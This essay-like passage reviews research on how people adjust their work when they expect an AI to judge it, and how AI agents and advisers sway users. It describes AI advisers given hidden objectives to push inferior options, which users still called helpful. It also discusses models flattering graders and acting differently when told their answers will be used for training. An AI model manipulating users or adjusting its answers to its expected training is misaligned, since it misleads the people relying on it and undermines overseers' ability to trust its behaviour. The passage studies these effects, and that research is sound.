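The best evidence comes from job and college applications. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies, with 13,342 participants, on whether people present themselves differently when they expect an AI to assess them.

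In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. The researchers told each of them, at random, that either an AI or a human would assess their approach to a task, without saying what the task was or what the assessor was looking for. On scales from 1 to 7, people expecting an AI rated their approach 6.00 for analytical thinking and 4.20 for intuition, while people expecting a human rated theirs 5.59 and 4.82. Those expecting an AI also believed much more strongly that their assessor would prioritize analytical qualities.

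Comparing an AI assessor with a human one understates the effect, because people adjust to humans too. Another study therefore included a group who described themselves with no mention of any assessment. Their average analytical score was 5.42, against 5.60 for people expecting a human assessor and 5.85 for people expecting an AI. Expecting an AI therefore raised the score by 0.43 points, but a comparison with the human assessor alone would have shown a rise of only 0.25. These changes are modest on a seven-point scale, but they could affect who gets a job. If an employer accepted only people scoring above 6, 27% of participants would qualify under an AI assessor but not under a human one.

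People risk nothing by describing themselves as analytical in an imaginary application. In later studies, Goergen and colleagues offered real places in a pool of research participants and truthfully told applicants that a ranking task would decide who got in. Applicants ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to between 10 and 26, and a lower total means the applicant claimed to be more analytical.

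| Participants | Median total, human assessor | Median total, AI assessor | Median total, AI assessor, after questioning their expectations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,789 | 18 | 16 | – |
| 2,321 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| 2,370 | 20 | 19 | 21 |

The last column is the most relevant to Friedrich's rule. In the second row, the researchers asked some applicants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, without saying what those expectations were, and the effect disappeared. In the third, they asked for a reason why the algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, and the effect reversed. In the newspaper model's terms, the researchers changed B's expectation without changing A, and B's conduct changed accordingly. However, writing about intuition may lead people to think of themselves as more intuitive, whoever assesses them. A group that did the same writing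 before a human assessment would have helped to rule this out.

The researchers also found some evidence among real applicants. They advertised two jobs on the freelancing site Upwork that were identical except that one had an AI assessor. Among the 278 applicants, those for the job with the AI assessor described themselves as slightly more analytical (4.41 against 4.02). This evidence is weaker because the site did not allow proper random assignment.

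The studies give good evidence that people form expectations about an AI and act on them, but not that this behavior served the goals of any AI or employer. Goergen and colleagues point out that applicants may be wrong to believe that AI favors analytical traits. If so, the applicants resemble the minister who softens a bill for a committee that has no view of it, and the employer may hire people who do not suit the job.

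### Captions, keywords and detectors

Paid workers also change what they produce when they expect an AI to judge it. For *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) hired 208 Americans online to write captions for 20 photographs. They told 105 of them that ChatGPT would grade the captions and 103 that a graduate student would. Both groups saw the same three criteria, and a caption earned a dollar if it ranked in the top 30% for its photograph. Workers competed only against others with the same kind of grader, so expecting a lenient grader gave them no reason to relax.

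Workers who expected ChatGPT to grade their captions wrote longer ones than workers who expected a human grader (251 characters on average, against 229) and took less time (85 seconds, against 94). They were also 9.7 percentage points more likely to use outside tools, nearly double the other group's rate. Among captions of equal length, theirs were worse by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation, depending on who or what scored them. This comparison is less reliable than the others because the expected grader affected caption length, and people who write 250 characters for a human may differ from those who write 250 for a machine.

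Workers may have expected ChatGPT to reward length and miss carelessness. Or they may always have wanted to cut corners, and expecting a human reader restrained them. In that case, the graduate student has the influence and the AI has little. The experiment had no group without a grader, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

Job applicants sometimes describe such adjustments. *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), a study of AI systems that conduct job interviews, found 41 Reddit users and 9 interviewees who deliberately used certain keywords. One Reddit user compared answering the questions to writing for a search engine. People who discuss tactics on a forum are hardly typical applicants, so these accounts show that the behaviour exists but not how common it is.

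The evidence on AI detectors, software meant to recognise text written by AI, is much thinner. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people to write opinion pieces with a chatbot and warned 12 of them that a detector would analyse the result. He then showed 251 judges pairs of texts, one from each group, and asked which one a human had written. They chose the warned writer's text 54% of the time. But the warning made no measurable difference to the writing. Both groups mostly pasted what the chatbot gave them, with overlap scores averaging 0.95 for warned writers and 0.98 for the others, where 1 is an exact copy.

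Tabach's statistical test treats the 1,999 judgements as independent, although they concern only 41 texts. A few unusually human-sounding texts in the warned group could produce the whole result. He also alternated writers between the groups instead of assigning them at random, and writers faced no consequences if caught. Consequences probably matter a great deal. Tabach cites a study of medical students in which plagiarism fell from 21% to 2% in later year groups after their school introduced detection software and penalties.

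University applicants have more to lose, yet *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports that by 2025 most of them submitted at least one essay written mainly by AI, against explicit rules. Among international applicants the share was close to 70%. Fear of detection evidently did not stop them. It may have stopped some of the others, but we cannot tell from a count of AI-written essays who was afraid and who simply preferred to write their own.

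### An agent that argues for one side

The effects are far larger when the AI responds. *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) studied 50 professionals who estimate causes and effects from data. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, working out whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or end an advisory programme.

*AI advice and expert judgment* (Stephen D. Turner, 2026) lists four analytical decisions that the work involved, each with two defensible options. For example, analysts had to choose between measuring yield per hectare and yield per unit of operating cost, and between counting every farm equally and giving more weight to those that produced more. For each decision, a coin toss determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change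 its mind if the data clearly supported the other.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. An option's share rose by 72 percentage points, from roughly 14% to 86%, when the agent favoured it instead of its rival. The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect of 17 points, which could be due to chance. But in an analysis the researchers had not planned, the assigned leans correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

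The analysts' own accounts showed little of this influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. An investigator who relied on interviews or the final report would have missed most of the influence, even though the agent had exercised it openly in a conversation the same day.

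The trial is excellent evidence of how people respond to advice, but it cannot detect advance compliance. It varies what the AI favours, as a wish-based measure should, but the analysts could not know which option it favoured until it began to argue. Suppose one of them has learned from months of using Claude that it dislikes a certain statistical method, and she no longer considers that method. She leaves it out whichever way the coin falls. Such omissions are equally common in both groups, so they cancel out when the researchers subtract one group's choices from the other's. Oberman's advice model has the same limitation. The trial also compared two options chosen beforehand, so it cannot show whether analysts have stopped thinking of a third.

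KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade report on the trial, notes that an agent with no assigned lean chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A person who works with such an agent every day could learn its preferences well.

KIberblick also reports that on 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position. On 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Some analysts may have got used to waiting for an agent's opinion before forming their own, which would be a kind of advance deference to whatever the agent prefers. But they knew the statistical methods better than farming, and may have had no opinion to offer.

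### An experiment with a silent AI

To measure advance compliance, researchers need to let people know what an AI favours and then keep the AI silent until those people have chosen. The example below uses invented numbers to show one way to do this.

Four hundred analysts receive the same farm data and choose either yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost as the measure for their reports. All are told that an AI reviewer will grade the reports and that a good grade earns a bonus. The researchers tell a random half that the reviewer tends to give higher grades to reports that use yield per hectare, and tell the other half that it has no preference. The reviewer sends no messages, and the analysts work without an AI assistant because an assistant's suggestions could also favor one measure.

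Suppose that 120 of the 200 analysts in the first group choose yield per hectare (60%), and 90 of the 200 in the second (45%). The difference is 15 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary by chance from one such experiment to another, is:

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 200) ≈ 0.049, or 4.9 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from about 5 to 25 points. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the effect could be small or quite large. If nobody moved away from the favoured measure, about 27% of the analysts who would otherwise have chosen yield per cost (15 of every 55) changed their minds. The reviewer has not yet done anything, so Dahl's M would have no act to measure.

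Researchers can run this experiment without lying to the analysts. They can instruct one AI reviewer to favour yield per hectare and another to be indifferent, then describe each accurately to the analysts. Herdağdelen and colleagues gave their agents preferences in a similar way. The AI's preference and the analyst's expectation then change together, so the 15 points are a wish-based measure of the AI's influence. If the researchers described a preference the AI did not have, the result would show only how suggestible the analysts are about AI.

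A third group, told that the reviewer favours yield per cost, would help show how far the reviewer could shift people's choices by changing its preference. If only 35% of that group chose yield per hectare, the full range would be 25 points.

Naming two options reminds analysts of the one they might have stopped considering, so a second version of the experiment could leave the choice of method open. Readers who do not know which group each analyst was in would record every approach tried in the saved code and notes. These records cannot show that a particular analyst never thought of a method. But if half of one group tries a method and only a third of the other does, the researchers can tell that attempts are missing from the second group, though not which analysts would have made them.

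### Pleasing the researcher or trusting the AI

Analysts who learn that a reviewer favours yield per hectare, and are then asked to choose a measure, may well guess what the study is about. Some will give the answer they think the researchers hope for. They are also anticipating a reaction, but it is the researchers' reaction, and the researchers would wrongly count the answer as deference to the AI.

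This problem may be smaller than it sounds. Tabach cites an earlier study with more than 12,000 participants in which telling people the hypothesis did not change the results. At the end of his own experiment, he asked the writers what they thought it was about, and none of them guessed correctly. The proposed experiment gives a much stronger hint than his did, so its designers should mention the reviewer's preference among other facts about the reviewer, such as its preferred length and layout. They could also make the favoured measure more work to calculate, so that pleasing the researcher takes extra effort.

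Trust is harder to control for. An analyst may choose yield per hectare because she thinks an AI trained on thousands of studies probably favours it because it is the better measure. She would choose it even if nobody were going to grade her, so she is not adjusting to any reaction. To tell trust from deference, researchers have to vary the AI's ability to grade her as well as the measure it favours.

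They could add two more groups of 200 who hear the same descriptions of the reviewer but also learn that its grades will affect nothing and nobody will see them. Suppose that 54% of these analysts choose yield per hectare when the reviewer favours it and 45% when it is indifferent. This 9-point gap, which remains without any reward, reflects trust or a wish to please the researchers. The other 6 of the original 15 points depend on the reward.

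With groups of this size, though, the 95% interval for those 6 points runs from about −8 to 20, so the experiment could easily show that people adjust to the AI without showing why. Narrowing the interval to 5 points on either side would take about 1,500 people per group, or 6,000 in all.

An easier approach is to tell everyone that a coin toss decided the reviewer's preference. The preference is then unrelated to which measure is better, so trusting the reviewer is no reason to follow it. However, telling people about the coin toss makes the purpose of the study very obvious.

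### When everyone already works with AI

The group told that the reviewer is indifferent can still be influenced by AI, because its members may have spent years learning what AI systems favor and may bring those habits to the experiment. Suppose that only 35% of analysts would choose yield per hectare in a world without AI, but 45% do so now because the assistants they use at work usually suggest it. The experiment would measure an effect of 15 points when the whole effect is 25. Random assignment does not correct this underestimate, because both groups have the same history.

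The no-assessment group in Goergen and colleagues' study has this weakness too. Its members described themselves without expecting an assessor, but some had probably been writing applications for automated screening for years.

Researchers can compare current work with work from before these systems became common, but subjects, training and fashions have also changed since then. A better comparison is possible when an organisation is about to introduce an AI reviewer. It could choose at random which teams get the reviewer first, as the Danish tax authority did with its audits, announce the choice three months ahead, and compare the teams' work during those months. Any difference would have to come from anticipation, because the reviewer would not yet have read anything. An organisation can seldom introduce a new system everywhere at once, so it would have a practical reason to randomise the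 order. Teams that expect the reviewer later may also start preparing early, which would make the difference too small.

Disclosure laws may also help researchers measure advance deference. Illinois and New York City require employers to tell applicants about certain uses of AI in hiring, and the European Union's AI Act imposes similar duties. When such a rule takes effect, applicants learn about systems that some employers were already using. A researcher could compare applications to those employers before and after the change, although a law that applies everywhere on the same day leaves few unaffected applicants for comparison.

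### Whose power it is

An analyst who writes for an AI reviewer may be deferring to whoever controls it. In Herdağdelen and colleagues' trial, the agent's lean came from hidden instructions that any company deploying an agent could write. The 72 points therefore measure the influence a deployer could have through the agent. The agent that chose the same options in 91% of runs had no assigned lean, so its preferences presumably came mostly from its training. The developer may never have intended them.

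Users often cannot tell when an AI adviser has a hidden objective. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people discussed financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote an inferior option. These advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer such an option by roughly five to eight, and most people still called them helpful. A user who learned to anticipate such an adviser's wishes would be complying with whoever set the objective, while believing the wishes were the AI's own.

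Researchers can separate the parties' effects by changing one party's wish at a time and telling people about the change. If analysts' choices return to 45% after they learn that their employer has told the reviewer to ignore the choice of measure, the employer can end the effect, but did not necessarily want it. An employer who has never noticed the reviewer's preference has no wish about the measure, and on Nagel's definition has no power over that outcome, only the capacity to acquire it. The same is true of a developer who has never considered how to measure a farm's yield.

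That leaves the model, whose tendencies come from training. The experiment does not have to settle the philosophical question of whether such a tendency amounts to a wish. It can test whether analysts would choose differently if the tendency changed and they heard about it. If they would, but no person wants the present result, it seems best to say that the model influences the analysts and that nobody is using it to do so. The consequences may still be serious, since thousands of analysts in unrelated firms could make the same debatable choice.

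### AI systems that anticipate reactions

AI systems can also be in B's position. A model complies in advance when it softens a criticism because it predicts that the user will be annoyed, or when it gives the answer it predicts its training will reward. Several studies from 2026 examine how models respond to rank and authority, but most do not test for anticipation.

Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, had pairs of identical models rate the sentiment of film reviews. He then introduced one as a senior expert and the other as a junior trainee, showed each its partner's rating, and let both revise. The junior moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials and the senior in 24%. Rank had a clear effect, but the models gave their first ratings before they knew about rank and revised them only after seeing their partner's. Like the analysts with their agent, the junior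 was responding to an opinion its partner had already given.

Lee (2026), in *The Authority Expectancy Effect in Multi-Party Conflict*, asked six models to judge disputes between people of different standing, such as a professor and a student who each claimed that the other had struck first. A medical report protected the student when the student held it, but this protection reversed or disappeared when the professor held the same report. The models were judging other parties, and the experiment did not vary how either party might react to the verdict, so it does not show whether the models anticipated reactions. Burton (2026), in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, reports that AI agents of lower status are more likely to follow harmful requests, which is obedience rather than anticipation.

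The design of *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching* (2026) is closer to Friedrich's subject. Two agents play coauthors in a debate. In one condition, the junior learns that the senior is particularly sensitive to colleagues who rush into print and that this could affect how the senior judges them, so the junior has a reaction to predict. A test of anticipation should compare the junior's first statement with and without that information, because its later statements may be replies to the senior.

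Such comparisons are much easier with models than with people. A researcher can run the same model hundreds of times, with no memory of earlier runs, and change a single sentence. This removes the problem of a comparison group that has heard about the threat. The results are still hard to interpret, since a model told to play a junior academic may write cautiously only because junior academics do so in the texts it learned from.

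Anticipation of training is harder to establish, because training changes a model whether or not the model predicts anything. If the people who grade its answers prefer flattery, it will come to flatter them, just as an official may avoid a subject out of habit after the original reason has gone. To test for anticipation, a researcher has to keep the model's training the same and change what it expects. The researcher could tell the model in half of its runs that developers will use its answers for further training, and in the other half that they will discard the answers. A reliable difference between the two sets of answers would be good evidence that they depend on an expectation about training. But a model that recognises the set-up as a test may instead be predicting how the researcher will react.
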